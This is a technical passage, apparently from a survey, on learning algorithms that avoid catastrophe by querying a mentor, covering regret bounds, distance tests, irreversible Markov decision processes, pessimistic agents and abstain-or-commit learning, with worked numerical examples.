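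### Hedge with occasional answers

Hedge works like the Weighted Majority algorithm in the first section, with the policies on the list as its experts. Here it changes the weights only after a random query, when it multiplies the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor by exp(−s), where s is the step size.

Suppose the list has N policies, and the best of them disagrees with the mentor m times. If the learner had to act on Hedge's proposals in every round, its expected number of mistakes would be at most

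[m + log N / (ps)] / (1 − s).

The term log N / (ps) is the cost of finding a good policy. It grows as p shrinks because the learner sees only a fraction p of the disagreements. Dividing by 1 − s allows for the harm that large steps do when Hedge overreacts to a good policy's occasional errors. But the learner follows the mentor in a random fraction p of the rounds and makes no mistakes there, so the whole bound is multiplied by 1 − p. Setting s = p makes the two factors cancel:

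expected mistakes ≤ m + log N / p².

In the example, m is about 100, log N is 8.5 and p is 0.1, so the learner makes at most about 950 mistakes in a million rounds.

This bound comes from Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*. Their motivating case is a platform that must decide which posts to flag as harmful but can send only k of them to human reviewers. The problem is a variant of label-efficient prediction, in which a learner sees the losses of its options in only k of the T rounds, and only after it has chosen. The best possible regret in label-efficient prediction is of order T/√k. Russo and colleagues let the learner find out the best option before it chooses in those k rounds. Once k exceeds T^(2/3), this lowers the regret to order T²/k². With 100,000 queries in a million rounds, the regret falls from about 3,200 to 100, ignoring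 a logarithmic factor.

This improvement is surprisingly large, since the learner gets answers it can be sure of in only a tenth of the rounds. It comes from the cancellation above, where the queries offset the harm done by larger steps, so Hedge can learn faster in all the other rounds too.

Russo and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so in general no algorithm can do much better. Since k cannot exceed T, T²/k² is never below 1. This guarantee therefore cannot ensure that total regret goes to zero when the learner may lose a full unit on each mistake, so the learner also needs the distance test.

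### The distance test

Suppose the mentor's cutoff is 0.3, and the learner has stored a "yes" at 0.20001 and a "no" at 0.30003. The input 0.2 arrives and Hedge proposes "no". The nearest stored "no" is about 0.1 away, far beyond the limit of 0.0001, so the learner asks the mentor. The stored "yes" is only 0.00001 away, but it does not count because it is not an example of the proposed action.

The next input is 0.29998, and Hedge again wrongly proposes "no". This time a stored "no" is only 0.00005 away, so the learner answers "no" without asking the mentor. This is a mistake, but by local generalization, copying the mentor's answer from that distance lowers the payoff by at most L × 0.00005.

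The learner acts on a proposal only if the mentor chose the same action for some input within the limit, so no mistake lowers the payoff by more than L × ε^(1/n).

### Mistakes times cost

Since p = 1/√(εT), the term log N / p² equals Tε log N. With smooth inputs and a policy class of VC dimension d, the expected number of mistakes is at most

Tε × [d log(41/ε) + 1/σ].

With adversarial inputs and a class of Littlestone dimension d, it is at most Tε × d log(eT/d). Apart from logarithms and the factor for smoothness, both are about dTε. Multiplying by the largest possible cost of a mistake gives

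additive regret of order dTε × Lε^(1/n) = dL × T × ε^(1 + 1/n).

In the example with L = 1, 950 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001 to the regret give a total regret of at most 0.095.

To turn this bound into one on multiplicative regret, Plaut and colleagues divide by the learner's lowest payoff, using the lemma from the previous section. This requires a floor for the learner's payoffs, which the distance test provides. If the mentor's payoffs never fall below some floor and ε is small enough, the learner never loses more than half of that floor in any round. Multiplicative regret is then at most 2/floor times the bound on additive regret. With a perfectly safe mentor, the learner in the example never has a payoff below 0.9999, so its multiplicative regret is also at most about 0.095, and it has at least a 91% chance of surviving all million rounds.

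### Counting the queries

The learner asks at random in about pT = √(T/ε) rounds, or 100,000 in the example. The queries triggered by the distance test are harder to count.

The learner can make one of these queries at an input close to one it has already stored. In the example, it asked about 0.2 although it had already stored 0.20001, and it could ask again at 0.20002 and 0.20003 if Hedge kept proposing "no". Only about 1/ε points can be more than ε^(1/n) apart in a bounded region of n dimensions, but this would limit the number of queries only if each one came that far from all the stored inputs.

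Plaut and colleagues repair this packing argument by separating the queries according to whether Hedge's proposal was right. A query that followed a wrong proposal counts as one of Hedge's mistakes, which they have already bounded. If the proposal was right, the mentor's answer matches it, so no earlier stored input with that answer can have been within the limit, or the learner would not have asked. The queries that followed correct proposals and received the same answer are therefore far apart, and the packing argument applies to them.

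In the example, this allows at most 10,000 such queries for each of the two actions. Adding the 950 mistakes and the 100,000 random queries brings the expected total to at most about 121,000, or 12% of the rounds.

### Choosing ε, and the price of dimension

A smaller ε makes mistakes rarer and less harmful but requires more queries. If ε = T^(−a), regret goes to zero when a is greater than n/(n + 1), and the share of rounds with a query goes to zero when a is less than 1. Both conditions hold for any a between 0.5 and 1 when inputs are one-dimensional, but only between 0.91 and 1 when they have ten dimensions.

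Plaut and colleagues choose a = 2n/(2n + 1). Apart from constants and logarithms, this gives

- regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and
- a number of queries of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

The next table gives these rates for a million rounds, without the constants and logarithms. The last column shows how many rounds it takes until the learner asks in only 10% of them.

| Dimension n | Distance limit | Regret | Rounds with a query | Rounds until 10% |
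|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 25% | 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 53% | 10²² |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 72% | 10⁴² |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 97% | 10⁴⁰² |

The learner has to collect examples throughout the input space, and the number it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of that space. With ten measurements per input, it would have to play 10⁴² rounds to become as independent of the mentor as a learner with one measurement per input is after a million.

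The omitted constants make this worse, because the bound on queries includes the n-th power of the greatest distance between two inputs. With ten measurements that each lie between 0 and 1, this factor can reach 100,000. The proved limit on queries is then higher than the number of rounds. The theorem shows that the learner eventually becomes self-sufficient, but for inputs like X-ray images, it does not guarantee any independence within a realistic time.

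In their follow-up paper, Plaut and colleagues generalize the method and obtain slightly different rates. Over a million rounds, these give a regret of about 0.03 with queries in 3% of rounds for one dimension, and a regret of about 0.53 with queries in 53% of rounds for ten dimensions.

### One run, every payoff function

The learner never sees a payoff. Its actions depend only on the inputs, the mentor's answers and its own random choices, so changing only the payoff function would not change them. Its regret bound therefore holds simultaneously for all payoff functions that satisfy local generalization, even one chosen after the run is over.

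A hospital, for example, could judge the same series of decisions by the chance of avoiding death and by the chance of avoiding permanent injury. The bound would hold for both measures, each with its own L. A bandit algorithm has no such guarantee, because the rewards it receives determine what it does next. But a learner that ignores payoffs cannot learn from warnings such as a minor injury.

### What the learner has to know

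To build the cover, the learner needs to know a policy class that contains the mentor's policy, but it doesn't need to know how smooth the inputs are. With more than two actions, it runs one copy of the algorithm per action to predict whether the mentor would take that action, and the bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

The learner also needs to know T in advance to set ε. Plaut and colleagues suggest running the algorithm in phases of doubling length, as with the Nash confidence bound algorithm. This keeps queries rare, but the regrets of all the phases add up, and the earliest phases contribute most. For one-dimensional inputs and phases that start at one million rounds, the rates in the table add up to about 0.05. A learner that doesn't know T can keep its total regret small by starting with a long phase, but this method does not make the regret subconstant.

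The strength of the guarantee depends on the mentor. If the mentor has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, the learner can have about the same chance and still meet the guarantee.

Plaut and colleagues use the previous section's example of a mentor with one hidden interval to prove that the task is impossible without local generalization. Hedge would still make few mistakes in that example, because the bound on mistakes does not use local generalization, but nothing would limit the harm from each one. A different assumption might work instead, and Plaut and colleagues mention Bayesian inference as a possibility.

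Computation is another obstacle, because the running time per round is at least proportional to the number of policies on the list. The 5,000 cutoffs in the example are manageable, but half-spaces in ten dimensions have VC dimension 11, and for a million rounds the formula for the size of the cover gives about 10⁸⁰ policies. For standard online learning, other researchers have found methods that call an optimization routine a few times per round instead of going through the whole list. Plaut and colleagues are optimistic that these methods can be adapted.

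### Thresholds against an adversary

When the adversary fully controls the inputs, the main theorem does not cover policy classes with finite VC dimension but infinite Littlestone dimension, such as thresholds. In the first section, an adversary forced a learner of thresholds to make endless mistakes by always presenting the midpoint of the interval where the cutoff could still lie.

With local generalization, this trick does little harm. The adversary's first input is within 1/2 of the cutoff, the next within 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. The loss from a wrong answer is at most L times the input's distance from the cutoff, so the total loss is at most L even with infinitely many mistakes. If the learner asks the mentor in each of the first 20 rounds, the total loss from all later mistakes is less than L/1,000,000.

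Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for one-dimensional inputs that works against any adversary, provided the mentor's action changes at only a limited number of points. Like the learner with equal cells in the previous section, the learner here asks the mentor once in each interval of width 1/g and reuses the answer there. But after an interval has received T/g inputs, the learner splits it in half and asks again in each half.

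Mistakes can happen only in intervals where the mentor's action changes. An interval of width 1/g contributes at most T/g × L/g to additive regret before it splits. The half that contains the change contributes at most half as much, the next half a quarter as much, and so on, so each change adds at most 2LT/g² in total. If inputs lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm makes at most 5g queries. For thresholds with L = 1, a million rounds and g = 20,000, additive regret is at most 0.005 with at most 100,000 queries. These figures include all constants.

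So a learner with a mentor and local generalization can learn some classes that are impossible to learn in standard online learning. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether such a learner can learn every class with finite VC dimension.

### Can a learner recognize unfamiliar inputs?

The guarantee assumes that the learner can perfectly measure how far an input is from earlier ones, in a way that tracks risk. Recognizing unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection, is an unsolved problem, but Plaut and colleagues argue that measuring these distances should at least be easier than constructing a full encoding of the inputs. In the follow-up, they concede that perfect detection "remains a major open problem" and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

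If the learner underestimates a distance, it may copy an answer that is fatal for the new input, whereas overestimating one only leads it to ask an unnecessary question.

Underestimates are common when the distance comes from the internal features of an image classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A standard distance measure scored 0.537. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and other common remedies do not solve this problem. The result shows that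 features that are good for one task may hide differences that matter for another, although the learner's task is slightly different, since mistaking a dog for a cat is harmless if the mentor would treat both alike.

Detectors do better at detecting faults in simulated control tasks. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) tested eight of them on a lunar landing game with nine kinds of artificial anomaly. Several reliably detected corrupted observations, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were hard to detect. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026) tested fifteen detectors in six environments, and the best had an average AUROC of 0.958. When set to catch 95% of anomalous steps, it also raised false alarms on 12.8% of normal ones.

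Earlier results may overstate how well the detectors work. Detector scores tend to drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so comparing late scores with early ones can make a detector seem to work. Mittag and colleagues found that eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find anomalies in normal runs when scored this way.

A learner with a mentor could tolerate false alarms on 12.8% of familiar inputs, although the share of rounds in which it queries the mentor would then never go to zero. The 5% of unfamiliar inputs that the distance test misses are more worrying. If the test let through 5% of the 950 mistakes in the threshold example, and each of those carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the guaranteed chance of survival would fall from 91% to about 56%.

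An agent may benefit somewhat even if it recognizes only some risky situations. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that language-model agents became much safer and hardly less helpful when they could quit risky or ambiguous tasks. Quitting is cruder than asking a mentor for help, though.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which Plaut co-wrote, is the most direct test of when to ask for help. A program trained on easy versions of a task faces harder ones, and at each step it can either act or hand control to an expert and incur a penalty. The paper compares 23 ways of deciding across 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, often beat more sophisticated methods. In 10 environments, simple measures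 of the program's own confidence did significantly better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

These experiments measured reward minus the cost of help, not the risk of catastrophe, and the program did not learn from the expert's actions. They are therefore better evidence about the detector than about Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, which compares each proposed action with the mentor's past answers. Danesh and colleagues blame the weak results mainly on decision rules that were too simple, such as a fixed threshold on a single score. In 10 of the 19 environments, a decision rule trained with access to the expert and the test tasks did substantially better, so there were often better times to ask for help than these methods could find.

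## Earning reward where some states cannot be left

Payoffs in the survival model of the last two sections measure only the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so a self-driving car that never leaves the garage would have a payoff of 1 in every round despite being useless. The model also compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs. In practice, an agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, and a good mentor might have avoided the ones where the learner ends up. Plaut and colleagues address both problems in their 2026 follow-up paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They prove that a learner can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while querying the mentor less and less often, even if some of the learner's moves are irreversible.

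### Markov decision processes and Heaven or Hell

The usual model of a world where some states cannot be left is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each round the learner observes its current state, picks an action, earns a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to the next state. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Rewards add up instead of multiplying, but one bad move can still ruin the total by trapping the learner in a state where the reward is always 0.

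An MDP is communicating if the learner can get from any state to any other. In a multichain MDP, the learner may enter a region it cannot leave. Maillard, Mann and colleagues point out in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019) that the standard guarantee, regret of order √T, holds only for communicating MDPs, where a learner can eventually recover from any mistake.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why a learner without outside information cannot succeed in every multichain MDP. The learner starts by choosing left or right. One action leads to Heaven, which gives a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to Hell, which gives 0. The learner can never leave either state. Suppose it goes left with probability q. Its expected loss over T rounds is q(T − 1) if Hell is on the left and (1 − q)(T − 1) if Hell is on the right. The larger of these is at least (T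 − 1)/2, or about 500 over 1,000 rounds. In a bandit problem with added rewards, the learner could switch to the better action in the second round.

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) described two environments where the first output decides whether all later rewards are 1 or 0, and noted that no single system does well in both. Plaut and colleagues explain that the learner can neither neglect an untried action, which could lead to paradise, nor risk taking it, since it could also lead to disaster. One answer from a good mentor is enough to solve the problem.

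### One sequence of states or two

There are two ways to define additive regret in an MDP. One is the extra reward that the mentor's actions would have earned in the states the learner visited. The other is the mentor's total reward minus the learner's in separate runs from the same starting state, where each reaches the states its own actions lead to.

For example, suppose a robot works in a warehouse for 1,000 rounds. Every round in the warehouse pays 1 whatever the robot does, but one wrong move takes it down a staircase that it cannot climb, and every round at the bottom pays 0. The robot makes this move in round 100 and earns 100 in total, while the mentor never makes it and earns 1,000. In the states the robot visited, the mentor's actions would have earned the same as the robot's, because the payoff in each state doesn't depend on the action. The robot's regret is therefore 0 when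 the two are compared on the states the robot visited, but 900 when the mentor's total comes from its own separate run.

The first definition is common because it makes guarantees possible even when there are traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examine a related standard, asymptotic optimality, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent meets it if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position. They note that an agent in a trap meets this standard, since the best policy would do just as badly from there.

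The standard also encourages recklessness. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that meets the strong form of the standard will, with probability 1, either cause any given event, including its own destruction, or lose the ability to cause it. The proof assumes that the agent cannot get close to the maximum reward forever, so it must keep trying everything in case something is better. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar point about regret that starts afresh in each episode. A learner can keep this regret sublinear even if it enters a trap, because in later episodes it is compared only with policies that also start in the trap.

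The survival model also compares the learner and the mentor on the learner's own inputs. This comparison still reveals a fatal mistake because that round's payoff already includes the risk. In an MDP, as in the warehouse, a disastrous move may at first earn as much reward as a good one, so Plaut and colleagues use separate runs.

### From full feedback to rare queries

Their proof is a series of three reductions. A reduction turns any algorithm that solves one problem into an algorithm that solves another, so the result does not depend on Hedge, the learning method in their original mentor algorithm.

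The first reduction takes a learner that needs the mentor's answer in every round and makes it work with only k answers in T rounds. In each round the learner proposes an action, then queries the mentor with probability k/T. It updates only after a query. Because it makes each proposal before the random decision to query, the queried rounds are a fair sample of all rounds. The expected number of mistakes over the whole run is therefore T/k times the expected number in the queried rounds.

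For example, suppose the mentor follows one of four known policies that choose between two actions. This class has a Littlestone dimension of at most 2, so a learner with full feedback makes at most two mistakes. If the learner instead queries the mentor in only about 31,600 of a million rounds (about one in 31.6), its expected number of mistakes is at most 2 × 31.6, or about 63.

This low number depends on the assumption that one of the policies always agrees with the mentor. Without that assumption, the usual bound on mistakes in the sample is of order √k, which gives T/√k for the whole run, or about 5,600 mistakes in the example. That is too many for the rest of the proof if each state consists of two or more measurements.

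### From rare queries to avoiding catastrophe

The second reduction adds the distance test from the previous section, so each mistake loses at most L times the distance limit. For states with n measurements, Plaut and colleagues set this limit to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k, the number of random queries, to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 1 and a million rounds, the limit is 0.001 and k is about 31,600, as in the example. If L = 1, the 63 mistakes add at most 0.063 to the additive regret of the survival model. When states are numbers between 0 and 1, the distance test and the mistakes add at most about 2,100 queries, so the learner asks in at most 3.4% of the rounds.

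### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The third reduction does not change the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues show that any learner with low enough regret in the survival model also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor in an MDP. Their survival guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that have nothing to do with danger. A car that always stayed in the garage would avoid catastrophe, but it would earn nothing and could not meet this guarantee.

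To use this, they split the regret into two parts:

- State-based regret is the mentor's reward on its own run minus what its actions would have earned in the learner's states.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor's actions would have earned in the learner's states minus what the learner earned there.

The state-based regret and the action-based regret add up to the difference in total reward between the two runs. For the robot at the bottom of the stairs, the state-based regret is 900 and the action-based regret is 0. If only useful work earned reward, a robot that sat idle in the warehouse for 1,000 rounds would have an action-based regret of 1,000 and no state-based regret.

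Action-based regret is easy to bound because the learner loses nothing in rounds where it does what the mentor would do, and at most 1 in any other round. The regret in the example with four policies is therefore at most 63.

State-based regret is harder to limit, since one mistake can affect every later round. The proof follows the gap between the places where the mentor and the learner are likely to be. For any set of states, we can compare the probability that the mentor is in it in a given round with the probability that the learner is. The gap is the largest such difference over all sets. The argument then goes as follows:

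1. Both runs start in the same way, so the gap is 0 in the first round.
2. The gap can grow only when the learner's action gives different chances of reaching some set of states than the mentor's action would. In the warehouse, this set could be all the states upstairs.
3. Choose one such set for each round, and let the payoff of an action be the probability that it leads into that set. These payoffs satisfy local generalization if the transition probabilities do.
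4. The total growth of the gap is then at most the learner's additive regret in the survival model with these payoffs.

If R is the bound on that regret, the gap never exceeds R. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the mentor's expected advantage from being in better states is at most R per round, or T × R over T rounds.

Neither the learner nor its designer has to know which sets to choose, because the survival guarantee covers all suitable payoff functions at once.

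The survival guarantee has to be subconstant because it is multiplied by T. If R stayed at 0.1 however long the run was, the bound on state-based regret would be a tenth of the greatest possible reward, and the learner might never catch up with its mentor. In the example, R is 0.063, so the bound on total regret is 63 + 1,000,000 × 0.063, or about 63,000, which is 6.3% of the greatest possible reward.

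### The final rates

For a policy class with VC dimension d and σ-smooth states, the final theorem gives

- regret of order L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ), and
- a number of queries of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), times a factor that depends on d, σ and the n-th power of the greatest distance between two states.

If the class has Littlestone dimension d, the theorem also covers states that are not smooth, and the term 1/σ drops out. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

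With one measurement per state, the exponent is 3/4. For a million rounds, that gives about 31,600, or 3.2% of the rounds. With ten measurements per state, the exponent is 21/22, which gives about 534,000, or 53%.

The other factors matter too. Suppose L, d and the hidden constant are all 1, and σ is 0.1. With one measurement, the regret bound falls to 10% of the greatest possible reward after about 12 billion rounds. With ten measurements, the bound exceeds 100% of that reward until about 10⁴⁵ rounds, so it is uninformative before then.

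These slow rates come from having to explore an n-dimensional space, not from the irreversible moves. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which a learner can recover from every error.

Smoothness is a stronger assumption here than before because it limits how small a trap can be. Once a learner enters a region it can never leave, its next state lies in that region with probability 1. A σ-smooth distribution allows this only if the region has probability at least σ under the baseline distribution, which can be any fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. With σ = 0.1 and a uniform baseline, every trap must fill at least a tenth of the state space. The version for classes with finite Littlestone dimension allows traps of any size, including single states.

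### Why sublinear regret is enough

Sublinear regret was far too weak a goal in the survival model, but it is enough for rewards in an MDP if the mentor is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected total reward. A learner that falls into a trap early loses an amount proportional to T, so expected regret can be sublinear only if the probability of this goes to zero.

Suppose a learner that falls into a trap earns 1 less than an optimal mentor in every later round. Over a million rounds, a learner that falls in during the first half loses at least 500,000. In the example with four policies, expected regret is at most 63,300, so the probability of such an early fall is at most 63,300/500,000, or about 13%. This limit shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) as the number of rounds, T, grows. The total number of mistakes with a fixed loss, like a dented bumper, can still increase with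 T.

The argument fails if the mentor is not optimal. Suppose the mentor earns 0.9 in every round, while the learner earns 1 per round in 90% of runs and, in the other 10%, falls at the start into a trap where every reward is 0. The learner also averages 0.9 per round, so its expected regret against the mentor is 0 however long the run is, even though it has a 10% chance of ruin.

The proof by Plaut and colleagues contains a stronger guarantee that rules out this learner. Since the gap never exceeds R, the learner's probability of being in any given set of states in any round is at most R higher than the mentor's. Anyone who enters a trap is still there in the last round, so the bound for that round covers the whole run. In the example, the learner's chance of ending in a trap is at most 6.3 percentage points higher than the mentor's, whether or not the mentor is optimal.

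### Learning to do better than the mentor

The learner in these theorems sees no rewards and can only imitate its mentor. If the mentor is safe but mediocre, the learner will be mediocre too. Kosoy had earlier designed a learner that can do better than its mentor in MDPs with finitely many states and actions.

This learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes how the world might work and how the mentor might act in it. The mentor must meet two conditions. It never takes an action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward, so it never enters a trap, and in every state it has at least some small probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The algorithm repeats these steps:

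1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and for a fixed number of rounds plan to follow the policy that would be best if it were true.
2. Before each action, check whether the mentor might take it in this state according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise, query the mentor.
3. Update the probabilities after each observation, and discard any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

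In Heaven or Hell, the two hypotheses are that the mentor always goes left and that the mentor always goes right. Neither action passes the check, so the learner asks the mentor, and the answer shows which world the learner is in.

The learner can outdo its mentor. Suppose two actions are both safe, one pays 1 and the other pays 0, and the mentor picks between them by a coin flip. A learner that always asked the mentor would earn 0.5 per round on average. Kosoy's learner finds out that both actions are safe and then learns from experience which one pays, so its average reward approaches 1. Its regret is measured against the best possible policy, not the mentor's.

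Kosoy discounts future rewards by a constant factor per round. If the discount makes about a million rounds matter, the regret bound is of order 1,000,000^(3/4), or about 31,600. With high probability, the number of queries is of order 1,000,000^(1/4), or about 32. But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power of 3/2. Even with ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32, which raises the bound to about a million and makes it uninformative at a million rounds.

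The safety check also requires a mentor that never makes a fatal mistake. The learner treats any action the mentor might take as safe, so if the mentor takes a fatal action once in a million rounds, the learner could classify that action as safe and take it regularly.

### Pessimism about unknown worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes far weaker assumptions about the world. Its agent has a prior over a countable set of world-models, which can include every computable environment. The next observation may depend on the entire history, so no state has to repeat.

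In each round, the agent keeps the most likely models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds some fraction β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward among these models. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst-case reward plus a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

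This pessimism makes the agent avoid anything that has never happened before. For any event, such as an explosion, there is a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the first explosion, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps this model on its list. The worst case for any action that causes an explosion is then zero reward, so the agent either does something else or asks.

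If the model has an initial probability of w, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w. With w = 0.0001, β must be 0.999999 for this bound to be 99%. The designers do not have to describe or even anticipate the event, as long as the agent's set of models includes it. If the mentor never causes the event either, it will probably never happen. The same reasoning applies to welcome events, so a very pessimistic agent would also avoid being the first to cure a disease.

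Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of asking goes to zero and that the agent's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. It can be higher, as in an example where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

These results hold only in the limit and do not bound regret or queries after any given number of rounds. The comparison of rewards also starts from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap would count as a success. The separate result about unprecedented events addresses much of this problem. The agent is also computationally feasible only for very simple sets of models.

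Cohen and colleagues propose a related agent called Mentee, which lets the mentor do all the exploring and asks more often when it expects to learn more. It has similar guarantees in the limit. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and agents built for asymptotic optimality.

### Rollouts, resets and the price of each assumption

Maillard and colleagues let the learner request rollouts, which are trial runs of a policy it specifies. In a large class of multichain MDPs, their algorithm has regret of order √T and needs only about log T rollout steps. The learner can use a rollout to discover that a plan fails before committing to it. But someone has to run the trial, so the method seems best suited to problems with a reliable simulator or another setting where failure does no lasting harm.

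Most other work assumes that traps don't exist or don't last. If the environment restarts every ten rounds, a learner can solve Heaven or Hell by trying each action in a separate episode. It loses nine rounds of reward once, no matter how long it plays. In a communicating MDP, it could find its own way back. Both assumptions are reasonable for a video game, but Cohen and colleagues warn that they are much more dangerous than ordinary simplifications for a robot that can crash. An algorithm may fail catastrophically if it wrongly assumes it can always recover, whereas wrongly assuming normally distributed noise often makes it do only slightly worse than expected.

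Other researchers give the learner prior knowledge, such as a list of catastrophic actions, or a safe policy with periodic restarts. The learner then needs no mentor, but somebody must already know where the dangers are.

The next table gives the rates for a million rounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in the regret. The benchmarks differ, since Kosoy compares the learner with the best policy and Plaut and colleagues compare it with the mentor.

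| Approach | States | Regret | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillard and colleagues | Finite | 1,000 | 14 steps of rollouts |
| Kosoy | Finite, with a finite list of hypotheses | 31,600 | 32 queries |
| Plaut and colleagues, n = 1 | Infinite | 31,600 | 31,600 queries |
| Plaut and colleagues, n = 10 | Infinite | 534,000 | 534,000 queries |
| Cohen and Hutter | Any world in a countable set | No finite bound | No finite bound |

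The methods for finite states seem to need much less help, but the constants in their regret bounds contain part of the difficulty. According to Plaut and colleagues, the regret bound of Maillard and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of states. Rounding each measurement to one of ten levels could make an infinite problem finite, but ten measurements would give ten billion states. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the learner a set of examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with its own queries.

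## Learning without a mentor: abstaining, safe defaults and the risk of ruin

A learner without a mentor, a simulator or a second chance can still decline to act. An automated trader can stay out of a market it doesn't understand, and a delivery robot can stay indoors in a storm. But abstaining earns little and usually reveals nothing about which other actions are safe. The learner therefore has to try the risky action sometimes, and every guarantee requires some limit on the harm a trial can do.

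### Abstain or commit

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, reduce the problem to two actions. In each round the learner sees an input of n numbers, then either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to following a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Rewards add up in this model, but they can fall without limit, as the logarithm of a payoff does when the payoff approaches zero. The learner sees the reward for committing, plus some random noise, only in rounds when it commits.

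An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Two assumptions replace the mentor's help. First, committing has a positive reward at the origin, because the existing policy works on familiar inputs. Second, the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. For example, if the input is a single number x and the reward for committing is 1 − |x|, the reward is positive between −1 and 1, but falls to −9 at a distance of 10 and −999 at a distance of 1,000.

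The inputs are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution. Regret is additive, and the benchmark takes the better action in every round.

### Why a blind first trial can cost infinitely much

Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can lead to infinite expected regret. Suppose committing pays 1 minus L times the input's distance from the origin, and the learner commits in the first round whatever the input is. Abstaining would have paid 0, so the expected regret of that round is at least

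L × (expected distance) − 1.

Some distributions have an infinite expected distance. In the standard Cauchy distribution, half of all draws lie within 1 of the center, but extreme draws are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Later rounds can't make up for the loss, because the learner never does better than the benchmark in any round. The same argument works if the learner commits blindly with some fixed probability or first abstains for a fixed number of rounds.

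### Why caution may not be enough

A cautious learner would commit only on familiar inputs, but these may never arrive. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds. In one possible world, the payoff from committing is 1 everywhere. In another, it is 1 at the origin but 1 − LT at distance T.

Until it first commits, the learner sees only rewards of 0, so the probability q that it ever commits is the same in both worlds. In the harmful world, a single commit loses LT − 1, so expected regret is at least q(LT − 1). In the harmless world, a learner that never commits misses a reward of 1 in every round, so expected regret is at least (1 − q)T. For any q, at least one of these bounds grows in proportion to T. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the larger bound is at least about 500. So no learner can guarantee sublinear regret, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that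 the learner should always abstain in this situation.

### The trusted region

Their algorithm explores only where it knows that a mistake has a limited cost. Before the first round, it takes a ball around the origin with radius log T and covers it with small cubes whose sides are T^(−1/(n+2)) long. For each cube it records the number of commits so far and their average reward. In each round it does the following:

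1. If the input lies outside all of these cubes, abstain.
2. Otherwise, take the cube's average reward and add one margin for noise and another for differences within the cube.
3. If the result is negative, abstain. The record for this cube then never changes again, so the learner abstains there permanently.
4. If the result is not negative, or the cube has no record yet, commit and update the record.

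For one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the radius is 13.8 and the cubes are about 2,760 intervals, each 0.01 wide. If the noise has a variance of 1, the margin for noise is about 10.6/√k after k commits. Suppose the payoff from committing is 1 − |x|. Near x = 13, where the loss is 12, a single commit is usually enough to rule out the interval. The learner needs about 5 commits near x = 6 and about 115 near x = 2, where the loss is only 1.

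Inside the ball, the algorithm keeps committing until the evidence shows harm, so it relies on the ball's limited size for safety. The reward is positive at the origin and changes by at most L per unit of distance, so no commit loses much more than L log T, which is 13.8 when L = 1 and T is one million. A sum over a million rounds can absorb many losses of this size. But if the rewards were logarithms of payoffs that multiply, one such loss would reduce the total to about a millionth of its value.

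### Dimension and unfamiliar inputs

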